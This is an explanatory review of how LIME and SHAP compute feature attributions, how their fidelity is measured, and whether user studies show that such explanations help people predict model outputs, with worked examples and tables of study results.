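# Do fidelity failures in LIME and SHAP explain why people gain so little at predicting models?

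## How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction, and how human prediction is tested

Many machine-learning models are too complex for a person to follow from input to output. For example, a lender's neural network may return the probability that an applicant will repay, but a loan officer can't work out the reason for that number from the network's thousands of weights. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are two popular methods for explaining individual predictions. They work on any model because they only run it on chosen inputs and record the outputs. Each method gives every input feature a score meant to show how much that feature contributed to the prediction. This set of scores is called an attribution.

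If an attribution describes a model well, people who study the attribution should get better at predicting what the model will do. Experiments have often found little improvement. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, saw clear gains in very few of the settings they tried. One proposed cause is that LIME and SHAP scores misdescribe the model. Whether they do depends on how each method computes its scores and on which of several meanings of "misdescribe" is used.

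### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) bases LIME on the idea that a model too complicated to summarize as a whole may still be nearly linear around any single input. LIME fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one around that input, and uses the surrogate's weights as the attribution.

To explain why a classifier labels a film review positive, LIME first represents the review as a row of ones, one for each word present. It then makes perturbations, which are altered copies of the input, by changing a random selection of the ones to zeros, which deletes the matching words. The number of deleted words is also random, so some copies lose one word and others lose nearly all of them. LIME runs the classifier on every copy, records the output, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original review. Finally, it fits a linear model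 that predicts the classifier's output from the words that remain. For images, LIME grays out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. For tables of numbers, it adds random noise to each feature value, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) describe in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*.

The surrogate is the solution of

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

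Here $x$ is the input to explain and $f$ is the complex model, whose output for a classifier is the probability of one class. $G$ is the set of permitted surrogates, here linear models, and $g$ is one of them. Each perturbation appears twice, as $z$ in the form the model takes as input and as $z'$ in the on-off form the surrogate takes. The weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the perturbation and the input grows, at a rate set by the kernel width $\sigma$, which the analyst chooses. The sum is therefore a squared error weighted toward perturbations near $x$. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for surrogates with at most $K$ nonzero weights and to infinity for all others, which caps the explanation at $K$ features. Solving this capped problem exactly is intractable, so LIME first picks $K$ features with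 Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares, with each perturbation's error still weighted by $\pi_x(z)$. In their simulated experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 perturbations per prediction and ten features per explanation.

They also named two ways the method can fail. If the model curves sharply even close to the input, no linear surrogate will fit it. The on-off features may also be unable to express the reason for a prediction. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the color of the whole image, which no set of present and absent patches can capture.

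### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP starts from a problem in game theory that Lloyd Shapley solved in 1953: how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, let $S$ be some subset of them, and let $v(S)$ be the output to expect when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

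$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are added in random order. A Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding a feature, over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and $v(\varnothing)$, the expected output when no features are known. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They proved that, once $v$ is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores that have local accuracy and two further properties: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score cannot fall when the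 model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination.

The proof does not specify $v$. Most models cannot run with a feature left blank, so SHAP replaces absent features with values from a background distribution, a body of reference data. To find $v(S)$, it holds the features in $S$ at their actual values, fills in the rest from the background, runs the model, and averages the outputs. The background can be small. Slack and colleagues used ten points in their experiments, the centers of ten clusters in the data. The usual computation also draws absent features without regard to the known ones, a shortcut that is exact when features are independent.

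For example, a lender's model might use two independent features, a steady job and a clean repayment record, and half of all applicants have each. The model's approval probability is 0.9 for applicants with both, 0.3 for those with only the job, and 0.1 for everyone else. The explanation is for an applicant with both.

| What is known | Outputs averaged | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.35 |
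| Job only | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Record only | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Job and record | 0.9 | 0.90 |

If the job comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.35 to 0.60, a change of 0.25. If it comes second, it raises the expected output from 0.50 to 0.90, a change of 0.40. The job's Shapley value is the average of the two changes, 0.325. The record adds 0.15 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.225. The two values sum to 0.55, the difference between 0.35 and 0.90.

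With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets to evaluate, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about twenty features. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, gets around this by turning the problem into a regression much like LIME's. It fits a surrogate of the form $g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$, where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, by weighted least squares on the values $v(S)$. There is no complexity penalty, and the weight on a subset is

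$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present. With these weights the regression over all subsets returns exactly the Shapley values. In practice the software samples some of the subsets, so its scores are estimates.

LIME's weights fall with distance from the input, but Kernel SHAP gives a nearly empty copy as much weight as a nearly complete one. With ten features, a subset that contains only one feature and a subset that lacks only one each get a weight of 0.1, while a subset of five gets about 0.0014. The formula gives the empty and full subsets infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the model's values there. In the loan case, this fixes $\phi_0$ at 0.35 and the sum of the two scores at 0.55. The two one-feature subsets carry equal weight, so the regression only has to minimize $(0.25-\phi_{job})^2 + (0.15-\phi_{record})^2$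 under that constraint. The scores are again 0.325 for job and 0.225 for record.

### Three meanings of fidelity

Fidelity, which many authors call "faithfulness", is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Researchers measure it in ways that differ enough to produce opposite conclusions.

One family of measures compares the surrogate's outputs with the model's. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines faithfulness this way for explanations that people can use to simulate the model. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures it as the average squared difference between the two outputs over a stated distribution of inputs, and shows how much the result depends on that distribution. Burger trained a neural network on a synthetic task with two features, chose 50 inputs about which the network was almost undecided, and fitted a simple surrogate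 to randomly scattered points around each one. The squared difference averaged 0.0536 over all the scattered points but 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 from the explained input, which corresponds to a typical error of about 33 percentage points in the probability. Only about 4 percent of the scattered points land that close, so the region of most interest barely affects either the fit or the overall score. LIME weights points by distance to counter this problem, but Burger fitted these surrogates without the weights, so the figures are better evidence of a weakness in the measure than of how well LIME performs.

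Another family of tests removes features from the input and measures how the model's output changes. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the highly scored features, and a large drop indicates a better explanation. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those features, so a small drop is better. These tests need only a ranking of the features, not a surrogate model. However, they run the model on altered inputs, and the output may fall partly because those inputs are unusual.

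The remaining approach uses models whose workings the researcher already knows. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that could use at most ten features for any input, then measured what share of the features each model used appeared in the explanation. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them on two sets of product reviews. For models with explicit weights, *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) computes the share of the explanation's top $k$ features that are also among the model's top $k$. Sarpong and Commey describe another version, which plants a known shortcut in text data, confirms that the trained model relies on it, and checks whether the attribution ranks the shortcut words near the top. These results are easy to interpret because the answer is known, but the approach works only for models that are simple or deliberately manipulated. Comparing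 an explanation with the words a human would pick as evidence can't replace this test, since the model may have used other words.

An attribution can pass one of these tests and fail another because the tests check different claims about the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* with a four-feature model whose output on one input is 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An attribution with exactly those scores correctly predicts the effect of removing each feature alone. It ranks the first and second features highest, and removing both lowers the output by 14. An attribution with scores of 2, 1, 4 and 3 gets the effect of every individual removal wrong. But it ranks the third and fourth features highest, and removing both lowers the output by 19, so it does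 better on comprehensiveness. This happens because the third and fourth features interact. Each can substitute for the other, so the output falls little until both are removed.

The loan model is a milder case. Its SHAP scores name both features the model uses, so they pass a test of overlap with the known cause. Removing the top-scored feature, the job, lowers the approval probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so the scores also do well on a removal test. But a reader who assumes that losing a clean record lowers the probability by the record's score of 0.225 will expect 0.675 for an applicant with a job and a bad record, when the model outputs 0.3. The score is calculated correctly, but it measures an average change relative to the background, and the reader has used it to predict one particular change.

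Exact scores can also fail the known-cause test. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. In the model $3x_1 + x_2$, the first feature has three times the weight of the second, but it scores zero on an input where $x_1$ equals its average. A comparison with the model's weights would count that score as wrong, although the feature did not move this prediction away from the mean.

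Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because a list of scores doesn't specify what it should be accurate about. That has to depend on how the explanation will be used. When people use it to predict the model, the closest measure of what they need is how well the outputs it implies match the model's outputs on the inputs they will face. High recall of the right features is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how those features combine.

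### Testing whether people can predict the model

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tasks that have since become standard. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must say how to change the input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal changed the second task by showing participants an edited input and asking them to predict the model's output for it, which is easier to run at scale than collecting people's own edits. This tests something slightly different, because people who choose their own edit can rely on the feature the explanation makes most prominent, while predicting the effect of a given edit may require knowing about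 features with small scores or none.

Raw accuracy on either task is a poor measure of how much explanations help, because people can predict correctly without them. In forward simulation with two possible outputs, guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, the chance level in *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which studies both tasks with and without explanations. People can beat chance by using common sense, since a decent model is usually right and people often know the right answer. A better measure is the simulation gain, the rise in accuracy over a condition without explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures it for question-answering systems in two phases. A predictor first sees a passage, a question, the system's answer and a new question about the same passage, and guesses the system's answer to the new question. The predictor then sees an explanation of the original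 answer and guesses again.

In forward simulation, an explanation can reveal the answer if it belongs to the same input the person must judge, a problem that counterfactual simulation largely avoids. Hase and Bansal point out that a LIME display often includes the model's predicted probability, which the person can copy. Hiding that number does not help much with SHAP, because the scores and the starting value add up to the output. In the loan case, 0.35 plus 0.325 plus 0.225 is 0.9, so anyone who can add will predict approval. They would do equally well with a false attribution that assigned the whole 0.55 increase to the job and nothing to the record. Such a test cannot detect poor fidelity, since accurate and inaccurate scores with the same total produce the same human answers.

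An explanation can reveal the model's prediction even if it displays no numbers. LIME computes a separate attribution for each class, so people who see a picture highlighting the evidence for one class may guess that the model chose it. *Don't be fooled* (2023) shows that attributions computed for the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a statistical correction for explanations written in ordinary language. An explanation leaks, in their terms, if an observer can recover the model's output from the explanation alone. They compute the simulation gain separately for leaking and non-leaking items, then average the two equally. By their estimate, human-written explanations leaked about 85 percent of the time in one dataset and 97 percent in another. They treat leaks as something the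 measurement must control for, not as a fault in the explanation. However, the correction needs some items that do not leak, and a complete SHAP display leaks on every item for a reader who adds up its values.

The alternative is to keep explained inputs and test inputs apart. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants study explanations of one set of inputs, then predict the model's output on others without seeing explanations. *CoAX* (2026), which simulates how people reason with attributions, treats testing with the explanation and testing without it as separate conditions. Separation removes the shortcut, but it is also a harder test of the method. LIME fits its surrogate to the neighborhood of one input, and its objective does not reward accuracy on the distant inputs that a forward test may contain.

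## The small gains that need explaining

Much of the evidence that explanations do little to help people predict models comes from one experiment, in which Hase and Bansal tested LIME and four other methods on two kinds of data. One result for LIME was clearly positive, and several were inconclusive. They did not test SHAP, and later studies only partly fill that gap.

### The 2020 experiment

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Everyone had a short lesson on the method they would see and then took a quiz. Two people scored too low and a third finished implausibly fast, so the 2,166 responses come from the other 29, according to Hase and Bansal's conference talk. Ten of them took a second test with a different dataset and method, for 39 tests in all.

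One dataset contained sentences from movie reviews, which a neural network labeled positive or negative. The other was Adult, a table of personal records from which a second network predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks were right about 81 and 83 percent of the time. In each test the participant saw one kind of explanation:

- LIME listed five features with their weights.
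- Anchor gave an if-then rule that makes the prediction very likely whenever it applies.
- Prototype showed the most similar known case. It is a classifier in its own right, so it explained its own predictions and not those of the main network.
- Decision Boundary showed a series of edits that ends in the opposite prediction.
- Composite combined all four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the true labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and answered the same questions again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true label and the model's prediction, and predicted the model's output for an edited version of that input. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original prediction. The simulation gain is the change in accuracy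 from the first round to the second.

Hase and Bansal chose the items so that the model was right on exactly half of them, so guessing the true label would score 50 percent. Half of the edits changed the prediction. Participants also had to answer every item, unlike in an earlier human comparison of Anchors with LIME. However, no group went through both rounds without explanations, so the measured effect of an explanation includes any gain from seeing the same examples again and any loss from fatigue.

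The table gives the gains in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The left two columns and the right two columns split the same responses in different ways.

| | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations (%) | 62.67 | 70.74 | 69.71 | 63.13 |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
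| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only two of the twenty gains are statistically significant: LIME on the income data (p = .014) and Prototype on the counterfactual test (p = .032). LIME's gain on reviews is close to zero (p = .834).

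### What the intervals leave open

LIME's interval for reviews runs from a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 10.6, so the result is compatible with real harm, no benefit, or a benefit nearly as large as the one on the income data. It is often read as a finding that LIME does not help with text, but the interval is too wide to support that. LIME's intervals for the forward and counterfactual tests are about as wide. Each pairing of method and dataset had as few as three complete tests, and most of the extra participants went to Composite, so each LIME figure depends on a handful of people. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so narrowing the one for reviews to plus or minus five points would take almost four times as much data.

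The positive result is also less secure than it looks. Hase and Shen's 2021 survey of interpretability research notes that Hase and Bansal used a threshold of p < .05 without correcting for the number of tests. With twenty comparisons, about one would pass by chance even if no method worked. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it to .005 for the ten pairings of method and dataset. LIME's p-value of .014 would then not be significant.

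The study also cannot show that LIME works better on tables than on text. The two gains differ by about 10 points, but the uncertainty in that difference is about 13 points either way if the gains are treated as independent. People who used Composite on the income data saw LIME's weights along with everything else, yet they gained only 0.33 points. The extra material may have distracted them, or LIME's 11-point gain may have been partly luck.

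The experiment therefore shows only that explanations did not produce large, dependable gains across all methods and tasks. Even with the best method for each task, people were wrong on at least 18 percent of income items and 33 percent of review items. Any theory of why LIME "fails" on text has to explain an effect whose size is uncertain by several percentage points.

### A review that changed sides

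Hase and Bansal describe one item on which the explanations failed. The network had labeled this sentence positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The edited version was "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events," and the network labeled it negative. Participants who saw explanations got 7 of 13 answers right, and no method improved on the answers people had given without one.

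LIME's explanation listed five words, including the three that the edit replaced. Each word's weight was smaller than 0.04 in absolute value, against a baseline of 0.91, which is the surrogate's output when all five words are absent. Deleting any combination of the five leaves the surrogate's output between 0.71 and 1.11, far above the 0.5 at which the label would change. Someone who trusted the weights would reasonably have expected the edit to leave the label unchanged.

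Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME failed to find the features that the prediction needed. If they are right, deleting "bittersweet," "rich" and "human" would sharply lower the network's output, and LIME's surrogate did not capture this effect. But LIME's text perturbations only delete words, whereas the edits in this experiment replaced them with others that have similar numerical representations. The network might still classify the sentence as positive with the three words deleted. In that case their small weights are correct, and the prediction changed because of "devoid," which has no LIME weight because it isn't in the original sentence. Running the network on the sentence without the three words would distinguish the two explanations, but Hase and Bansal do not report that output.

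Another item had better results but required a similar guess. The network gave a positive label to both "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" and "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." Among people who saw LIME or Prototype explanations, correct answers rose from 3 of 6 to 5 of 6. LIME gave "sucks" a weight of −0.23 and identified "funny" and "moment" as positive. To use this, a reader had to guess from their knowledge of English that "bothers" would count about as much as "sucks." In their talk, Hase and Bansal suggest that individual words are probably a poor choice of feature.

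Edits to a table suit LIME better. For categorical columns, the LIME library perturbs the data by drawing replacement values from the training data, so the weight describes the difference between keeping the person's actual value and having another one. The edits to the income records also replaced values, between one and three at a time. If LIME is more useful on tables, this match between the scores and the question might be part of the reason, even if the scores for text describe the effect of deletions just as accurately.

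### The fidelity hypothesis

The fidelity hypothesis is that people gain little because the scores they read are wrong. As a causal chain, it runs as follows:

1. LIME or SHAP estimates its scores from a limited set of altered inputs and fits them into a simple sum.
2. The scores therefore misdescribe how the model responds on the inputs that people have to judge.
3. People who read the scores correctly expect the wrong output.
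4. Their mistakes cancel much of the benefit that accurate scores would have brought.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, reduce this to two links. The explanation must reflect the model accurately, and that accuracy must carry over into human understanding. They describe a large literature on the first link and call the second "largely untested." Showing that scores are inaccurate doesn't establish the second link. They point out that people may not notice an inaccuracy, or it may be in a part of the explanation they don't use for their decision.

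The hypothesis that fidelity failures explain the small gains makes predictions that an average gain cannot test. Explanations should help people on items where the output they imply matches the model's, and should leave people worse off than no explanation on items where it doesn't. An average near zero would then hide gains and losses of similar size. People's errors should also be the ones the explanation's scores imply. Accuracy should rise when those scores are corrected and fall when they are corrupted.

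If fidelity failures explain the small gains, people who receive exact scores should show a clear gain. Exact scores will not help much if they omit what people need to predict the model, or if people fail to use what the scores contain.

Hase and Bansal could not test these predictions because they reported no measure of LIME's fit on their items. They give no surrogate error, removal test or comparison with a known cause, so they measured the small gains but not the fidelity failures proposed to explain them. The weights under 0.04 are the closest thing to evidence of poor fit, but they come from one sentence and can be explained without poor fit.

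A basic measure of fidelity would have been easy to obtain. In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues called local fidelity "essential" and suggested estimating it from the perturbations and showing the estimate to the user. Each explanation from the LIME library comes with an R² score, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for.

Participants in the experiment could not judge how closely the explanation fit the network. For one review that began "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys," the display gave five weights that summed to −0.13, a baseline of 0.54 and a total of 0.41. It also gave the network's label, negative, but not the network's probability. They could see that the total fell on the correct side of 0.5 but not how far it was from the network's probability.

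Even a high R² would have answered only part of the question, because for text it measures how well the surrogate predicts the effect of deleting words. In the counterfactual test, people predicted the model's output after words were replaced, and in the forward test they predicted its output on other reviews. Hase and Bansal published their code, data and models, so other researchers could still compare the outputs that the explanations imply with the model's outputs on the test items.

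Participants' opinions of explanations are no substitute for measured gains. People rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. LIME received the highest average rating on both datasets, including 4.78 on reviews, where it improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings went with more correct answers, though they could not rule out a modest link. They also mention that some people found it hard to remember what they had learned in the forward test. *CoAX* points out that poor explanations and limited memory were both conjectures that Hase and Bansal did not validate.

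### Exact scores with a small gain

Other experiments have found little improvement. Hase and Shen summarize a 2018 study in which Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked people to predict a system that answers questions about pictures. Heat maps of the important image regions did not significantly improve their predictions. Telling people the system's answer after each guess, with no explanation, raised their accuracy by 30 points, so they were able to learn to predict the system.

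An experiment with text comes closer to testing the fidelity hypothesis. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) trained models to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task on which people do only slightly better than chance. Participants guessed the model's label for a review, then edited the review to reduce the model's confidence in that label. In the training rounds, highlights marked the important words, and both the highlights and the model's output updated as people typed. The test rounds had no highlights. One test review followed every two training reviews, so that participants had less to remember.

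None of the explanations, including LIME, clearly helped people predict the model's labels on test reviews. This was true for both BERT, a large language model of its day, and a logistic regression that adds up weights for individual words. The logistic regression's highlights came directly from its coefficients, so there was no surrogate to introduce approximation error. People who trained with the highlights predicted 54.5 percent of labels correctly (interval 51 to 58), compared with 53.1 percent (interval 50 to 57) for people who trained without them.

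Poor fidelity can't explain that result. The people who saw the coefficients did learn something. In the test rounds, their edits reduced the model's confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 points for the group that had not seen them. A person who knows a few influential words can push the output in one direction, but to predict the label they have to weigh all the words in a new review, including many whose coefficients they have never seen.

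The result shows that people can see exact scores and still get little better at predicting a model, at least when they must apply what they learned to new text. It does not show that LIME's scores for BERT were accurate, or that more accurate scores would have made no difference.

### LIME and SHAP compared

In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested SHAP as well as LIME in a user study. They analyzed answers from 46 people with a background in machine learning or data science, 24 of whom saw LIME explanations and 22 SHAP. Only twelve of the 46 had used explanation tools before. The model was a neural network that sorted homes in the Boston Housing dataset into low, medium and high price from five features. In a trial run, people had relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate, so the researchers renamed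 the features F1 to F5.

The first task tested comprehension. Participants studied explanations of three homes that the network had classed as low-price, then answered questions about how features influenced its prediction for two more. The network's confidence was high for one of these and much lower for the other, which was close to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Participants gained two points for a correct answer and lost one for a wrong answer. The SHAP group's average score fell from 8.18 on the high-confidence home to 5.55 on the borderline one. The LIME group scored 5.42 and 6.0, a difference that was not significant.

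The fidelity hypothesis could explain the drop, since near the boundary a small error in the scores can imply the wrong class. But Jalali and colleagues did not measure how accurate the scores were. They did find a fault in the display. SHAP rescaled its plots for each home, so a feature with a tiny score could still get a long bar, and some participants mistook it for an important one. The comparison also depends on a single pair of homes, which may have differed in other ways.

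In the second task, participants saw one home from each price class, with an explanation, and predicted the network's output for two new homes. The network had misclassified both new homes, so the true price class was the wrong answer for each. Participants then saw further explanations, which covered misclassified homes and counterfactual examples showing how a different input leads to a different class. Afterward, they answered the same questions about the two homes again.

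| Predictions of the network's output | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, first attempt | 15 | 20 | 9 |
| SHAP, after more examples | 23 | 17 | 4 |
| LIME, first attempt | 20 | 23 | 5 |
| LIME, after more examples | 31 | 15 | 2 |

On the first attempt, 34 percent of the SHAP group's answers and 42 percent of the LIME group's were correct, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among three classes. The extra examples raised these figures to 52 and 65 percent. After adjusting for differences between individuals, Jalali and colleagues found that scores on the full set of questions also rose significantly in both groups, though the evidence was weaker for SHAP (p = .030).

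These figures are not simulation gains, because nobody made predictions without explanations. The second attempt also used the same two homes, so some of the improvement may come from having more time to think about them. Most participants said the original explanations did not give them enough information to judge a new home. The additional explanations came from the same two methods, so if they caused the improvement, people became better at predicting the network without any change in how the scores were computed.

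## The case that local explanations are unstable and fit poorly

Arora and colleagues could show people exact word weights because their logistic regression model assigned a weight to each word. Complex models don't have such weights, so LIME and Kernel SHAP have to estimate scores instead, and the estimates can be wrong in several ways. The best evidence for the fidelity hypothesis concerns scores that fit the model badly no matter how many times the method is run. Scores also vary randomly between runs, but that is easier to fix.

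### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of complex models "must be wrong." If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation therefore has to misrepresent the model for some inputs. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time. A user who can't tell which cases it gets wrong has no good reason to trust it in any case.

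Rudin also argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs without describing how the model computes them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A surrogate that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions, even though the model never uses race. People could use this surrogate to predict the model's output for typical defendants, but they would go wrong when asked what the model would predict if only a defendant's race were different.

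Rudin's argument works best against explanations that stand in for the whole model. LIME is designed to imitate the model only near one input, and a SHAP score can be a true statement about an average, as the job's score is in the loan example. An explanation can leave things out without containing anything false. Rudin's argument does imply that a simple sum must mispredict a complex model somewhere, but we would have to measure how often that happens and whether the errors fall on the inputs that people have to judge.

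### Four faults

Critics use words like "unstable" and "unreliable" for at least four different faults:

- **Sampling noise:** a second run with the same model, input and settings gives different scores.
- **Dependence on settings:** the scores change when the analyst makes a different but equally reasonable choice, such as another kernel width.
- **Sensitivity to the input:** a tiny change to the input produces a large change in the scores.
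- **Poor fit:** the outputs that the scores imply differ from the model's outputs, even if the scores never change.

| | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Yes, from random perturbations | Yes, from sampled subsets of features | None if the background is fixed |
| Dependence on settings | Kernel width, bins, number of features | Background, number of subsets | Background |
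| Sensitivity to the input | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the model changes sharply |
| Poor fit | Yes | Yes | Yes, when features interact |

Exact calculation therefore removes the noise but not the poor fit, as the loan model shows. Its exact Shapley values imply an output of 0.675 (0.35 + 0.325) when only the job is known, but the correct value is 0.60. When only the record is known, they imply 0.575, but the correct value is 0.50. No pair of scores could match the correct values for all four combinations of known inputs, because the job and the record interact.

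### A stable surrogate with a bad fit

Poor fit is easiest to see in a model with one feature. Suppose the model outputs 1 when $x$ is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and the input to explain is $x = 1$. We draw samples from a normal distribution centered on 1 with standard deviation $s$, run the model on each, and fit a straight line to the outputs by least squares. We assume unlimited samples, so the fitted line has no sampling noise.

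With normally distributed samples, the slope of the fitted line equals the model's slope averaged over the samples. This model is flat everywhere except at its step at 0, so the average depends only on the sample density there. That density is $\varphi(1/s)/s$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The true slope at $x = 1$ is 0, since a small change to the input doesn't change the output. The table gives the fitted slope for three spreads, along with the point where the line crosses 0.5, which is where a reader would expect the label to change.

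| Spread $s$ | Fitted slope | Line crosses 0.5 at | Samples labeled correctly | Correct where the model outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.108 | −3.42 | 98% | Almost none |
| 1 | 0.242 | −0.41 | 92% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.176 | −0.09 | 98% | 95% |

At $s = 1$, a reader who trusts the line will be wrong about every input between −0.41 and 0. The line gives the right label for 92 percent of the samples, but it mislabels half of those for which the model outputs 0. The line from the narrowest spread is worse because it almost never predicts the change of label, even though its slope is the closest to the true local slope and it labels 98 percent of samples correctly. A reader who trusted that line would do no better than chance on a test with inputs drawn from the same neighborhood and balanced like Hase and Bansal's, where half of the edits changed the prediction.

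LIME's default procedure for tables is less local than this example. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. LIME divides each numerical feature into bins, usually four, at the quantiles of the training data. For every perturbation, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from that bin. For each feature, the surrogate receives only a 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the input's, or a 0 otherwise. The perturbation's weight depends on how many features share the input's bins, not on actual distance. For an input of (1, 1, 1), the perturbation (1, 1, 10000) can get more weight than (1, 2, 2) because it differs from the input in only one feature.

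Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on a model that outputs $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. With $x_2$ fixed at 2, the output is 8 when $x_1$ is positive and −4 otherwise. On each side of this boundary, both methods gave $x_1$ a score of the same size however far it was from the boundary. Someone who sees the score can tell that $x_1$ matters, but not whether a small change in $x_1$ would switch the output from one value to the other. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose a version of SHAP that draws its replacement values from near the input. Its scores do respond to the distance from the boundary, but they become more variable when the neighborhood is very narrow, because it contains few data points.

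### Noise between runs

Early work on noise focused on LIME. Visani and colleagues proposed stability indices that measure whether repeated runs of LIME on the same input select the same features and give them similar coefficients. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses a related measure for images, the average rank correlation between the scores from every pair of runs. Rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the features in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

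LIME's stability depends on the model and the data. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020) reports perfect stability for SHAP, while LIME's scores ranged from 0.20 in one setting to 0.95 in another. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) applied one of the stability indices to two types of classifier on the same datasets. LIME's scores for one classifier only weakly predicted its scores for the other, with a correlation of about 0.43.

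Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much explanations vary between repeated runs on the Adult income data, which Hase and Bansal also used. Patel trained a random forest on 12 features and explained its predictions for 120 people several times each. Each LIME run used 5,000 perturbations, and each Kernel SHAP run used 1,500 subsets of features with a background of 40 people. The median rank correlation between runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for Kernel SHAP. With either method, the top three features were usually the same in both runs, so a reader interested in the main features would rarely have noticed the variation.

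Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found much more variation when they resampled the background data. They ran Kernel SHAP five times on the same model and input, each time with a new random sample of 100 background rows. On a large credit dataset with ten features, the top-ranked feature for a neural network differed in 42.9 percent of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the feature that usually ranked first did so in 96 to 97 percent of runs.

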